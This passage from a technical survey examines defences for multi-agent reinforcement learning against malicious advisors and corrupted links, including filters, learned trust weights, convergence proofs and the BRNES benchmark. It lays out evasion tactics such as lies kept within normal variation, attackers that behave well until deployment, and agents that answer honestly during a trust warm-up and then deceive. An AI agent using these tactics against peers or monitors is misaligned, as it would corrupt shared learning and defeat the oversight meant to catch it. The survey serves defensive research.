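The figures are accuracy on new images. When the machines held different data, Krum and the median did worse than the mean even without an attack. Lei's experiment did not include this comparison. Digit recognition differs greatly from reinforcement learning, but the filters would have the same problem with agents that had explored different parts of a world.

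Bucketing, the remedy in the title, shuffles the reports into small groups, averages each group, and applies the filter to the averages. The averages differ less than the original reports, so the filter is less likely to discard honest advice. But one lying advisor corrupts the average of its whole group. If two of ten advisors are lying and the agent averages the reports in pairs, as many as two of the five averages may be false, which raises the attackers' share from 20% to 40%.

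*Centered clipping* starts from a reference value v and moves toward each report, but never by more than a set distance τ:

$$v_{new} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

An advisee could use its own Q-values as the reference. In the Left and Right example with τ = 1, the first round gives 2.34 and 4.79. Repeating it with the same reports brings the values to about 2.57 and 4.65, where they stop because the honest advisors' influence grows as the agent's values move away from theirs. Blending with the mean did not limit the drift in this way. A beginner with values of zero would still prefer Left at first, by 0.62 to 0.56, but would reach the same final values if it kept receiving the reports. A small τ slows learning from honest advice as well as from false advice.

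In *BE-CTDE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026) judge agents by their actions rather than by how similar their messages are, because honest agents with different states and goals may send different updates. Their system compares each agent's moves with those the shared policy recommended. Agents that deviate lose tokens, and an agent's token count determines how much it contributes to the next update. In simulated path finding, the full defence worked better than partial versions, even when most of the agents were malicious. It relies on a trusted coordinator and sensor data that has not been falsified, and it would miss an advisor that follows the policy perfectly while giving others false advice.

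### Learning the weights from a graph

Lei's method uses a graph neural network, whose connections follow a graph, to learn how much weight to give each neighbor. Each agent is a point in the graph, and a line between two agents means they can advise each other.

A student sends its state to its neighbors, and each replies with a list of Q-values. The first layer of the network adds up the lists with learned weights:

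$$A_i^{(1)} = f\left(\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} A_{ij} + b\right)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is agent j's advice to agent i, $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight, b is a learned constant, and f is a simple function applied to the total. The second layer repeats the calculation using the first layer's results, so advice can travel across two links. If agent 1 is linked to agent 3, and agent 3 is linked to agent 4, agent 1 can benefit from agent 4's knowledge without contacting it.

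The student takes the action with the highest combined value and updates its own Q-value from the reward. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the combined advice and that updated Q-value. In principle, a neighbor whose advice keeps disagreeing with the student's experience loses influence, even if other neighbors agree with it. One neighbor with good advice can outweigh several with poor advice, which is impossible with the median.

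With six honest agents in the cleaning task, the method needed 25%, 29% and 59% fewer steps than two-level Q-learning in the large, medium and small worlds. In routing, it needed 45%, 59% and 77% fewer. The agents asked for advice only during the first four episodes. In the grid worlds, agents that kept asking throughout training eventually did worse than agents that stopped, which Lei attributes to overfitting.

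There is much less evidence on malicious advice. Lei added one malicious agent and found no significant difference in reward, but describes that agent's advice only as detrimental. The later poisoning experiments tested Krum and the trimmed mean, not graph-based weighting, so it is unclear whether learned weights would withstand false advice that stays within two standard deviations. The method also did no better than the alternatives when a large share of the advice was almost random, or in a very small world that agents could quickly explore alone.

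The design also has two likely weak points. Each advisor has one weight across all states, so the weights share the weakness of any method that gives each advisor a single score. The second layer lets a liar reach agents it has no link to, because honest neighbors pass on its advice.

Learned weights could limit the harm from a hostile majority. In the related method of *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning* (2020), each agent measures how badly its neighbors' models perform on its own data and gives the worst ones little weight. This beat all the fixed rules in the comparison. When every agent but one was malicious, the honest one did as well as it would have alone. However, the malicious agents sent random values, which are easy to detect this way. A reinforcement learner has no fixed set of correct answers for such a test, but it could check each advisor's Q-values against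 recent rewards in its own replay buffer, at least for states it has already visited.

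## What can be proved when some agents or links are corrupted

A proof that a defence works covers every attack its assumptions allow, including attacks that experimenters did not think to test. A designer therefore has to check whether those assumptions hold in the actual system.

### Long batches and a single update

The most complete result concerns agents that learn one task together through a server. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, from October 2026, Maity and Mitra assume that N agents explore separate copies of the same task. A share ε of them, below one half, may send the server anything. These attackers know the task, the algorithm and everyone's data. (This ε is the attacker share and has nothing to do with privacy.)

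Learning proceeds in batches:

1. The server sends its current Q-table to every agent.
2. Each honest agent explores for a fixed number of steps without changing the table. For every action it tries, it averages the update target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, over all its visits.
3. The agents send these averages to the server.
4. For each entry, the server combines the reports with a form of trimmed mean and moves its own table toward the result, once.

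In most federated methods, agents update their own tables many times between messages, so the tables drift apart and a false report can pass as normal variation. Averaging over long batches makes honest reports more alike. Suppose the reward for a move varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5. Honest reports based on a single visit then differ by about 5, and a lie of that size looks ordinary. If every agent averages 100 visits, honest reports differ by only about 0.5. An attacker can still use Lei's trick of staying within two standard deviations, but that range is now a tenth as wide.

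Maity and Mitra prove that, with high probability, the largest error in any entry of the final table is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda N T}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}$$

Here T is the number of steps each agent takes, and λ is the smallest share of its steps that any agent spends on any one state-action pair. The formula omits logarithms and constants, which can be large. For example, $(1-\gamma)^{-5/2}$ is about 316 when γ = 0.9.

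The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the damage from attackers. Both shrink toward zero as T grows, so attackers can delay learning but cannot cause a permanent error. The result depends on honest agents in the same task all approaching the same numbers, a common target that machines with different data, like those in the digit-recognition tests, do not have.

### What a hundred agents gain

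A lone learner's error is of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda T}$. With 100 agents, the two terms are 0.1 times and ε times that error. The table gives their sum for several groups, again ignoring constants and logarithms, with the lone learner's error set to 1.

| Attacker share | 25 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
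| 40% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Adding agents stops helping much once the attacker share ε exceeds $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 10% for a group of 100. If 20% of the agents are attackers, growing the group from 100 to 10,000 lowers the error only from 0.30 to 0.21. Adding agents helps more if the number of attackers stays fixed. With ten attackers, growing the group from 100 to 400 cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.075. Longer exploration helps in every case, since taking four times as many steps per agent halves both terms of the error.

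Maity and Mitra prove that no other method can do much better. Their proof uses a task with one state, one action and a random reward, so the server only has to estimate the average reward. The server even sees every raw reward. Each agent is malicious with probability ε. Maity and Mitra construct two versions of the task whose true values differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$, and attacks that make the data look the same in both. Any method must therefore be wrong by about that much in at least one version, with probability at least 1/4.

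The upper and lower bounds nearly match, but the lower bound leaves out λ. Maity and Mitra conjecture that λ belongs there but do not prove it. The lower bound also depends less strongly on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 its multiplier is 10, while the upper bound's is 316, so the true damage could be about 30 times smaller than the upper bound.

The theorem also requires many agents and a lot of data. For the four-by-four grid with γ = 0.9, equal visits to all 64 entries and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, it requires at least 55 agents, each making more than 40 million moves. The algorithm may work well with less, but the theorem gives no guarantee for teams of four or ten.

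### How the method did in simulation

With plain averaging, one malicious agent in a thousand was enough to ruin the table. The robust version stayed stable with up to 20% of 2,000 agents malicious, although those agents lied in an obvious way, by adding 10,000 to each message.

Maity and Mitra also tried four standard small tasks, in which attackers sent either −1,000,000 or 1,000,000, whichever did more harm. Each figure is the largest error in the final Q-table. The figures depend on the scale of each task's rewards, so they can only be compared within a row.

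| Task | 1,600 agents, 0.25% malicious | 4,800 agents, 0.25% malicious | 3,200 agents, none malicious | 3,200 agents, 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| CliffWalking | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Taxi | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Blackjack | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Larger groups did better in every task, and malicious agents raised the error without destroying what had been learned. (The Taxi figures need caution. Elsewhere in the same results, 1,600 agents have an error of 0.51 with no attackers at all.)

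In these four tasks the attacker share never exceeded $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1.4% for 4,800 agents, so the tests can't show whether larger groups stop helping above that share. A comparison of attack types has the same limitation. A subtle lie of one standard deviation did about as much damage as three cruder attacks, but only five of the 2,000 agents were lying. The formula puts sampling error in that case at about nine times the damage from attackers, so differences between attacks would have been hard to see.

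The main theorem treats every step as an independent draw, but an agent's next state depends on its last one. To extend the theory to this case, Maity and Mitra have agents keep only one step in every τ, with τ large enough to make the remaining steps nearly independent. In one test, the formula for τ gave 140, which left only 60 of each agent's 8,400 steps and raised the error from 0.02 to 4.98. The lower error came from using every step, which the theorem doesn't cover.

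The other extension lets each agent explore only part of the task. The bound then depends on the smallest group of agents that covers any one entry, and attackers must be a minority in every such group. If only five of 100 agents reach cell B, three attackers among those five can corrupt its values. The server also has to know which agents belong to each group, because an attacker could claim to have explored the whole task.

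### Filtering without a server

In a network without a server, each agent has to filter the messages it receives. *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020) studies this for agents that face the same bandit problem and share individual rewards with each other. With probability ε, a malicious agent replaces its true reward with a random draw from some fixed distribution. Every agent uses a trimmed mean to estimate how good each option is.

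In their bound on lost reward, the main term for each inferior option is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(\Delta - 2\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2}$$

where Δ is how much worse that option is than the best one and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, corruption of 1% quadruples this term. At 4% the denominator reaches zero and the bound becomes useless. (The theorem's stated condition, ε < Δ/2σ, would allow nearly 20% here, which looks like a mistake.) Longer learning doesn't raise this limit, because the agents share single rewards and the spread of single rewards never shrinks. Averaging over long batches first is what removes the limit in Maity and Mitra's method.

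Dubey and Pentland also found that privacy and robustness conflict. Their private method shares noisy averages, while their robust method needs individual rewards, and they left combining the two to future work. Long batches might ease the conflict. One reward can change an average of n rewards by at most 1/n of the reward range, so as n grows, the noise needed for privacy shrinks faster than the average's chance variation. Neither paper proves that the combination works.

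The problem becomes harder when agents have different rewards, as in QD-learning, and the group wants the policy that is best for the average. For the current state and action, agent i updates its value as follows:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i\right) - \beta \sum_j (Q_i - Q_j)$$

The α term is the ordinary Q-learning update, and the β term moves the agent's estimates toward those of its neighbors. If every link works in both directions, an exchange changes the two agents' estimates by equal and opposite amounts, so the group's average stays the same. The agents reach the right answer because only rewards can change that average.

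Filtering out extreme values can shift the agents' average even when every agent is honest. Suppose five connected agents hold the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which average 2. Each ignores the highest and lowest value it receives. The agents at 0 discard the 10 and stay at 0. The agent at 10 receives only zeros, keeps two of them and moves toward 0, so the average falls. False values within the accepted range add further error. Each agent's own rewards keep correcting its estimate, so the result is usually near the optimum, but a small error in the values can change which action appears best.

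Better filtering cannot fully solve the problem if the agents themselves may lie. Lee and Panagou cite previous work showing that the honest agents' average reward generally cannot be recovered exactly. The earlier example with reports of −4, 0 and 4 showed why. The same ambiguity can change which action is best, for example when two agents report a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and a third reports 0 for left and 6 for right.

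| | Left | Right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average if the third agent is honest | 0.67 | 2 | Right |
| Average if the third agent is lying | 1 | 0 | Left |

Rewards are private, so nobody can tell which row is true.

### Counting copies from two links away

Lee and Panagou avoid this impossibility by assuming a weaker attacker. In their April 2026 paper, every agent is honest, and the attacker can only alter or block messages on up to F links in each round of communication.

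At each step, every agent sends its neighbors its Q-value for the current state and action, labelled with its name. It then passes on the values it has received so that others can compare copies. An agent accepts a value only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree.

The number 3F + 1 comes from the worst case. An attacker can use a link to mislead the agents at both ends, so F attacked links can plant a false value with 2F honest agents in the first round. Those agents then pass it on. In the second round, the attacker can alter F more copies. At most 3F copies can therefore be false, so a value with 3F + 1 matching copies must be true.

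Any two agents must have either no routes between them or at least 6F + 1, counting a direct link and each shared neighbor as one route. An attacker can spoil 3F of the 6F + 1, which leaves the 3F + 1 needed for the true value to get through. Numbers in between are ruled out because an attacker could then unbalance the exchange by making one agent accept its partner's value while the partner rejects the reply. The pairs with at least 6F + 1 routes must also form a single connected network.

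If these conditions hold at every step, and the agents keep trying every action in every state, all the Q-values converge with probability 1 to the optimal values. The algorithm behaves exactly like QD-learning on a network made up of the well-connected pairs, with no attacker. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate.

One way to build such a network is to link 6F + 1 hub agents to every other agent, which means seven hubs for F = 1. Lee and Panagou tested their method on ten agents arranged this way, with 42 of the 45 possible links. In a network of 100 agents, seven hubs need only about 14% of the possible links, but the hubs carry heavy traffic. An agent with nine neighbors sends nine numbers in the first round and up to 81 in the second. The conditions are easy to check, whereas many older defences require a kind of network robustness that nobody knows how to verify efficiently in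 large networks.

In the test, ten robots had to learn which pair to assign to each of six tasks. In each round, the attacker altered one random link, replacing values with 10,000. The agents that counted copies found the best pair for all six tasks, while those that used the older method of filtering extreme values chose the wrong pair for four. A value of 10,000 is easy to filter out, so the older method's mistakes probably came mainly from discarding honest values as well.

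This guarantee is useful when the agents share a trusted owner but their radio links are exposed. It doesn't cover a malicious advisor. If the agents can sign their messages, one intact copy identifies the true value, so the extra routes matter mainly when the attacker blocks messages.

### Extending the result beyond tables

In September 2026, Lee and Panagou's *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extended the method to actor-critic learning, in which each agent adjusts a policy (the actor) using an estimate of how good each state is (the critic). The agents share the parameters of their estimates instead of Q-values, as in the network that Figura and colleagues attacked. This lets them handle tasks too large for a table.

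This version needs fewer routes, mainly because it assumes a weaker attacker that can corrupt only F messages per step across both rounds combined. If the network provides r routes between well-connected agents, an agent accepts a message when r − F copies agree, and r only has to exceed 2F. For F = 1, three routes and two matching copies are enough, compared with seven and four in the earlier version.

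The result is also weaker because it does not guarantee the best policy. The parameters converge to the same limits as they would without an attack, but even without one, actor-critic learning can settle on a policy that small changes cannot improve but larger ones could. The proof also requires estimates that are linear in their parameters.

The experiment used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered messages on one or two links. Over five runs, agents using the new method earned about as much reward as agents without an attacker. Agents using a trimmed mean or an older projection method settled at visibly lower rewards. Lee and Panagou show these results as curves and don't give percentages.

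### When the attacker changes actions instead of messages

Checking messages does not protect against an agent that agrees to a plan and then does something else. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team whose central controller plans an action for every agent. An unknown, fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and may replace its own part. The controller sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but never learns which actions the agents took.

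The aim is a policy that does well even if the compromised agents do as much damage as they can. Sun and Wang measure failure by *security regret*. For each episode, this is the best return any policy could guarantee minus the return the chosen policy guarantees. They prove that no learner can keep security regret low from what it observes if the attackers can choose to do less damage than they could.

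Suppose a team can use either of two corridors, and each trip earns 1 point. A compromised robot can block one corridor but never does so during learning. The controller receives the same rewards whichever corridor is at risk, so it can do no better than guess which one is safe. If it guesses at random, half of its trips rely on a corridor that the robot could have blocked. Its expected security regret therefore grows by half a point per episode, even though every trip has earned the full point.

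Sun and Wang's learning algorithm has an expected security regret of at most the order

$$H^2 S \sqrt{AK} + E[D_K]$$

ignoring logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of episodes. $D_K$, the *response gap*, is the total difference between the returns the team could expect against the attackers' actual behavior and those it could expect against their worst behavior. If the attackers always do their worst, the gap is zero and the average regret per episode falls toward zero. An attacker that holds back is therefore harder to prepare for than one that attacks in earnest.

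The bound has limited practical value. For two agents with four moves each, 16 states and six-step episodes, the bound with its constants included improves on the trivial limit only after about 300 billion episodes. The algorithm must also solve a difficult optimization problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang don't show that a computer can do this efficiently.

### Faster learning can make an attack cheaper

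Agents usually accept advice to learn faster, so it matters whether learning faster makes them easier to corrupt. The clearest evidence comes from *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which studies strongly monotone games. These games have a single equilibrium, a point where no player gains by changing only its own choice. Players choose from a continuous range, such as how much of a product to make. Each player sees only its own payoff, and the attacker falsifies the payoffs that one player sees.

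In a simple version, two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. At the equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns 16. An attacker alters the profits the first firm sees, so that its best output always appears one unit lower than it is. The first firm then settles at about 2.67 units and its rival at about 4.67. The first firm's profit falls to 12.4, and its rival's rises to 21.8.

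Yao and colleagues design the false payoffs to equal the true ones at the new resting point, so the attacker has to make substantial changes only while the firms are still moving toward it. The faster they settle, the less the attacker has to change.

Their theorem covers any algorithm that converges to the equilibrium at a polynomial rate. If the expected squared distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks like $t^{-2\alpha}$, an attacker can mislead the players with total changes of the order $T^{1-2\alpha/3}$ over T rounds. The table shows this result for two published algorithms, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The last column omits a constant that depends on the game and the algorithm.

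| Algorithm | α | Total change needed | Average change per round, T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent with bandit feedback (2018) | 1/6 | $T^{8/9}$ | 0.22 |
| Mirror descent with a self-concordant barrier (2024) | 1/4 | $T^{5/6}$ | 0.10 |

Yao and colleagues also analyzed how much corruption players using the same two algorithms can tolerate and still reach the true equilibrium. The faster an algorithm converged, the less corruption it tolerated, and slowing it down by adjusting the learning rate made it more robust.

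These games have no states, advisors or shared goal, and the attacker corrupts payoffs instead of messages, so the result doesn't prove that every fast advisee is fragile. Maity and Mitra's method is a partial counterexample, since it learns faster than a lone agent and still removes the attackers' influence in the long run. But the mechanism could carry over to advising wherever an attacker needs to lie only until the learner settles.

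An attacker in such games may not need to falsify payoffs. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) shows that in two-player strongly monotone games, a player can bias the long-run outcome through its own exploration, given only a noisy signal of the random variations the other player is currently trying.

### What ordinary advising lacks

An ordinary advisee rarely meets the conditions of these theorems.

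| Assumption | Result that relies on it | How advising can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns the same task | Maity and Mitra | The advisor learned a different task, or is a language model |
| Liars are a minority for every entry | Maity and Mitra | The advisee has a single advisor, or several that share one faulty model |
| Advice does not reduce exploration | Maity and Mitra; Lee and Panagou | A false warning keeps the advisee away from an action |
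| Every agent is honest | Lee and Panagou | The advisor is the attacker |
| The attackers do their worst during learning | Sun and Wang, for regret that fades | The advisor behaves well until deployment |

Agreement among a majority of advisors is weak evidence if the advisors are not independent. Ten advisors that copied the same poisoned table will outvote nine honest ones and pull the trimmed mean toward the poisoned values.

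Maity and Mitra's results assume that agents gather data with fixed policies that try every action regularly, whatever the Q-table contains. An ordinary advisee chooses actions from its Q-table, so a false warning, like the −100 at B, can stop it from trying an action and gathering data on it. A designer who wants to rely on these results should reserve a share of moves for exploration that no advice can influence.

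Watkins and Dayan's theorem shows that a Q-learner converges to the same values however it chooses its moves, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and the theorem's other conditions hold. If advice affects only the choice of move, and the agent updates its table only from its own experience, it still converges to those values under these conditions, even if every advisor always lies. The theorem doesn't cover SARSA, whose values depend on the moves the agent makes.

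This protects the final policy, but a liar can still delay learning. Suppose an agent on the four-by-four grid explores on one move in ten and follows a liar on the rest. If the liar always directs it away from G, the agent will need at least 100 million moves, on average, to reach G for the first time. An advice budget removes most of this delay. With a budget of 1,000 recommendations, the liar can misdirect only 1,000 moves, and after that the agent learns as it would have alone.

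## Comparing speed and reliability with and without attackers

Few working systems meet the conditions of those theorems, so designers usually have to compare methods by experiment. The fastest method with honest advisors can be the slowest under attack, as happened when Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) tested BRNES (Byzantine Robust Neighbor Experience Sharing), a framework for agents that share Q-values. They compared it with AdHocTD and DA-RL in three simulated grids, with and without malicious advisors.

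### How BRNES works

BRNES agents move around a shared grid, and each keeps its own Q-table. At every step, an agent does the following:

1. **Decide whether to ask.** The agent calculates $\sqrt{B/B_{tot}}\,/\sqrt{n}$, where n is its number of visits to the state and B/B_tot is the share of its advice budget that remains. It asks if the result is between 0 and 0.1 and n is between 100 and 100,000.
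2. **Find neighbors.** It sends the request only to agents inside a square zone around itself.
3. **Collect noisy Q-values.** A neighbor answers if it has visited the state more often than the advisee and has budget left. It scrambles its Q-values before sending them.
4. **Blend.** The agent averages the replies for each action, then overwrites its own Q-value with 85% of the old value plus 15% of that average (w = 0.85).
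5. **Act.** It chooses a move and updates its table as in ordinary Q-learning.

Read literally, the first step makes agents learn alone for about 100 visits to a state and then ask at every visit, because the result stays below 0.1 from then on. Hossain and colleagues describe the rule as favoring rarely visited states, so their program may work differently. (Hossain and La list the same limits of 100 and 100,000 under the same symbols, so the apparent detection thresholds in their attack study may really be visit limits.)

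The zone reaches r cells in each direction, where

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{H \times W}{N}}$$

for a grid of H × W cells with N agents. Ten agents in a 10 × 10 grid have a radius of about 3.2 cells. If the agents are scattered at random, each has two or three others in its zone on average in all three test grids. The zone moves with the agent and every episode starts from random positions, so an attacker can't count on advising the same victim repeatedly.

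Changing an agent's neighbors does not lower the share of attackers among them on average. If four of ten agents are attackers, an honest agent has nine possible advisors, four of whom are attackers. Three neighbors picked at random from those nine will include at least two attackers about 40% of the time. An attacker could also wait near the goal, which every agent has to reach.

The noise protects advisors from an advisee that asks about every state in order to reconstruct their Q-tables. With four actions, an advisor sends the true Q-value for an action with probability

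$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/4}}{e^{\varepsilon/4}+3}$$

and otherwise sends one of its other three values for that state. At ε = 1, the setting in the main tests, it sends the true value only 30% of the time, and picking at random would give 25%.

At cell B in the four-by-four grid, the correct values are 10 for moving to the goal, 8 for moving into the wall and 6.2 for each of the other two moves. After the noise is added, the average replies are 7.8, 7.6, 7.5 and 7.5. The advice still shows roughly how good it is to be at B, but it barely shows which move is best.

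The noise made spying harder. Without it, an attacker that kept asking for advice could infer an advisor's movements more than 70% of the time within 3,000 episodes, and stronger noise lowered this rate. But the formal privacy guarantee looks doubtful. Every number in a reply comes from the advisor's own list, so some replies are possible from one advisor and impossible from another, which differential privacy does not allow.

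The blend reduces the effect of a lie but doesn't cap it. If one of three advisors overstates a value by 10, the advisee's entry rises by 0.5. An overstatement of 1,000 raises it by 50. BRNES has no range check to reject such a number, although one would be easy to add. Even if the agent always takes a particular action, advice at every visit would pull that action's entry about 57% of the way toward the advisors' average under the settings in these tests.

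The attackers in the tests shuffled their Q-values for the requested state and added errors about as large as the biggest reward. Hossain and colleagues chose this attack instead of a subtler one that imitates privacy noise, to keep the tests simple.

### Results in three grids

The agents had to reach a goal worth 10 points while avoiding obstacles that moved at every step. An episode ended when all the agents had arrived, or when the number of steps reached 100 times the number of cells in the grid. The small grid was 5 × 5 with five agents, the medium one 10 × 10 with ten, and the large one 30 × 30 with twenty. The table shows time to goal, which Hossain and colleagues define as the average total learning time, in seconds, before the agents reach the goal.

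| Grid | Attacker share | AdHocTD | DA-RL | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 91.3 | 699.7 | 552.4 |
| Small | 20% | 3,125.1 | 776.5 | 584.9 |
| Small | 40% | 4,170.2 | 970.1 | 754.2 |
| Medium | 0% | 750.2 | 1,032.7 | 1,188.9 |
| Medium | 30% | 14,845.5 | 2,470.1 | 1,598.2 |
| Medium | 40% | 15,640.1 | 2,660.2 | 1,877.8 |
| Large | 0% | 45,487.5 | 71,479.4 | 61,693.8 |
| Large | 30% | 164,852.8 | 95,172.9 | 73,740.8 |
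| Large | 40% | 245,425.7 | 146,295.7 | 103,787.3 |

In the medium grid with 40% attackers, BRNES was about 8.3 times faster than AdHocTD and 1.4 times faster than DA-RL. Without attackers, it was about 1.6 times slower than AdHocTD, and in the small grid it was six times slower. Hossain and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the noise and to the extra computation for the zones and the blend.

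BRNES's speed advantage over AdHocTD also depended on grid size. With 40% attackers, BRNES was 5.5 times faster in the small grid but only 2.4 times faster in the large one, so the factor of 8.3 is not a general estimate.

Dividing each method's time at 40% by its time without attackers separates reliability from speed.

| Grid | AdHocTD | DA-RL | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
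| Medium | 20.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Large | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

DA-RL withstood the attack far better than AdHocTD, although it was not designed as a defence. In the small grid, it slowed down by about the same factor as BRNES. DA-RL and BRNES agents both share Q-values and don't ask for advice during their first visits to a state. AdHocTD agents ask most often in states they have never seen, and they take the action that wins the vote. These differences may explain most of BRNES's lead over AdHocTD. BRNES's zones and blend could then account only for its smaller lead over DA-RL.

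One attacker among five agents made AdHocTD 34 times slower in the small grid. A second attacker increased that time by only another third. The tests started with attackers making up 20% or 30% of the agents, so they don't show what smaller share each method can withstand in the larger grids.

Hossain and colleagues also measured convergence in the medium grid with 30% attackers. BRNES converged in under 200 episodes, DA-RL after about 400 and AdHocTD after about 900. They measured convergence by the average difference between successive Q-values, which should approach zero. As printed, the formula subtracts the value of one move from the value of the next, and these should differ even in a perfect table (8 at A and 10 at B, for example). They probably measured how much each entry changed between updates. That would show when a table had stopped changing, but its final values could still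 be wrong.

### When the protection is worth its cost

BRNES costs time when nobody attacks and saves time when somebody does. Suppose a training run has either no attackers or 40% attackers, and p is the chance that it has them. The expected time for a method is then

$$(1-p)\,T_0 + p\,T_{40}$$

where $T_0$ and $T_{40}$ are its times in the two cases. Setting the expected times of BRNES and AdHocTD equal gives the break-even chance:

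$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{extra time without attackers}}{\text{extra time without attackers} + \text{time saved under attack}}$$

In the medium grid, BRNES takes 438.7 seconds longer without attackers and saves 13,762.3 seconds with them. It therefore saves time on average if the probability of attackers is above 438.7 / (438.7 + 13,762.3) = 3.1%.

| Grid | Extra seconds without attackers | Seconds saved with 40% attackers | Break-even chance of attack |
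|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 461 | 3,416 | 12% |
| Medium | 439 | 13,762 | 3% |
| Large | 16,206 | 141,638 | 10% |

BRNES has the lower expected time when the chance of an attack is above these values. They change little, to 15%, 3% and 15%, if the attack involves the lower attacker share that Hossain and colleagues tested in each grid. BRNES was faster than DA-RL in the small and large grids with or without an attack, and in the medium grid the two break even when the chance of an attack is about 17%.

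The designer only needs to judge whether p is above or below the break-even point. The chance of an attack may also depend on the choice of method, because a system that one lying agent can slow 34-fold is a more attractive target.

Expected time can be the wrong criterion if the system has a deadline. With a 2% chance of attack in the medium grid, AdHocTD has a lower expected time than BRNES (1,048 seconds against 1,203). But in a run with attackers, AdHocTD would take more than four hours and BRNES about half an hour.

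### What the comparison leaves out

The most important missing comparison is with agents that learn alone. False advice can't slow them down, so their time would be the same in every row for a given grid. In the medium grid, they would beat BRNES at any chance of attack if they took less than 1,189 seconds, and would beat it when 40% of the agents were malicious if they took less than 1,878. This could easily be the case, since BRNES's noise removes most of the information about which action is best, and its agents may learn alone for the first 100 visits.

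Experiments with language models show why this baseline is necessary. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), a model that combined deceptive peers' answers without considering their track records sometimes did no better than a model working alone, and sometimes did worse.

The attackers also did not adapt to the defence. An attacker that knew the rules of BRNES could stay close to its victim or send much larger errors. It could also target actions the victim rarely takes, because experience seldom corrects their values. Hossain and La later tried a subtler attack on a similar design with w = 0.90. When 40% of the agents were attackers, the number of steps to the goal rose by 64%.

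The results also do not separate the effects of BRNES's components. BRNES differs from AdHocTD in its zones, blend, noise, rule for asking and type of advice, and any of these could have helped or hurt. Separating their effects would require experiments that change one component at a time.

It is also unclear how Hossain and colleagues handled the rival methods. They describe the false advice as Q-values, but agents in the original AdHocTD send actions, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack worked on AdHocTD. It also gives no values for the two constants that control how readily AdHocTD agents ask for and give advice. Da Silva and colleagues set these constants to 0.5 and 1.5, and Ye and colleagues used 0.4 and 0.9 in their comparison.

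That earlier comparison ranked the methods differently, with DA-RL needing fewer steps than AdHocTD on large maps. In the BRNES tests without attackers, DA-RL took 1.4 to 7.7 times as long as AdHocTD. The two comparisons used different tasks, and the first counted steps while the second measured time. A method can need fewer steps and still take longer if each step requires more messages and computing.

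Hossain and colleagues ran everything on one laptop and don't say how many runs they averaged for the table, so the smaller gaps, such as the one between BRNES and DA-RL, may be partly due to chance. Nobody appears to have published a replication, although the code is public and rerunning the two smaller grids would take little computing power.

### Newer comparisons

Several more recent studies of other systems fill gaps left by the BRNES tests. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) analyzes a defence for agents that share what they learn about an ordinary bandit problem and trim extreme reports. The designer has to choose in advance the largest share of attackers, α, that the agents should tolerate, and the upper bound on lost reward is proportional to 1/(1 − 2α). Preparing for 20% attackers multiplies that bound by 1.7, and preparing for 40% multiplies it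 by 5, even if there are no attackers. An overcautious setting may therefore slow honest agents considerably.

The voting defence of Fang and colleagues remained effective under attack when each agent's rewards had a little random noise, whereas an older robust rule scored below 100 under the same conditions. In October 2026, *When to Intervene?* reported an attack that defeats the voting defence by changing actions at critical moments, so that the harm builds up over many rounds.

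*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attackers in networks of AI agents that assign each other trust scores during a warm-up period. The scores worked well against fixed attackers, which always lied. But an adaptive attacker, which answered correctly during the warm-up and lied afterwards, succeeded far more often than it did against agents with no trust scores. Testing only fixed attackers would have made the scores look safer than having none. Updating the scores after the warm-up restored much of the protection.

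*BARD-MARL* (2026) tests a system for detecting compromised traffic signals against a good range of attacks. Compromised signals may never change phase, report inverted queue lengths, have noisy sensors, or coordinate with each other. Each attack involves 10%, 20% or 30% of the signals, and a run without attackers serves as a reference. However, the attackers appear only after training, and the detectors are given the number of attackers, which a real operator would not know.

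*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows most clearly why many runs are needed. It tests a learner that receives judgments from several experts, one of them adversarial. Across 200 random seeds (starting numbers that determine every chance event in a run), a stabilized version chose correctly on every seed, while the standard version did so on about 16–39% of them, depending on the adversary. A single run of the standard version could easily have succeeded by luck and made it look safe.

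### A test procedure

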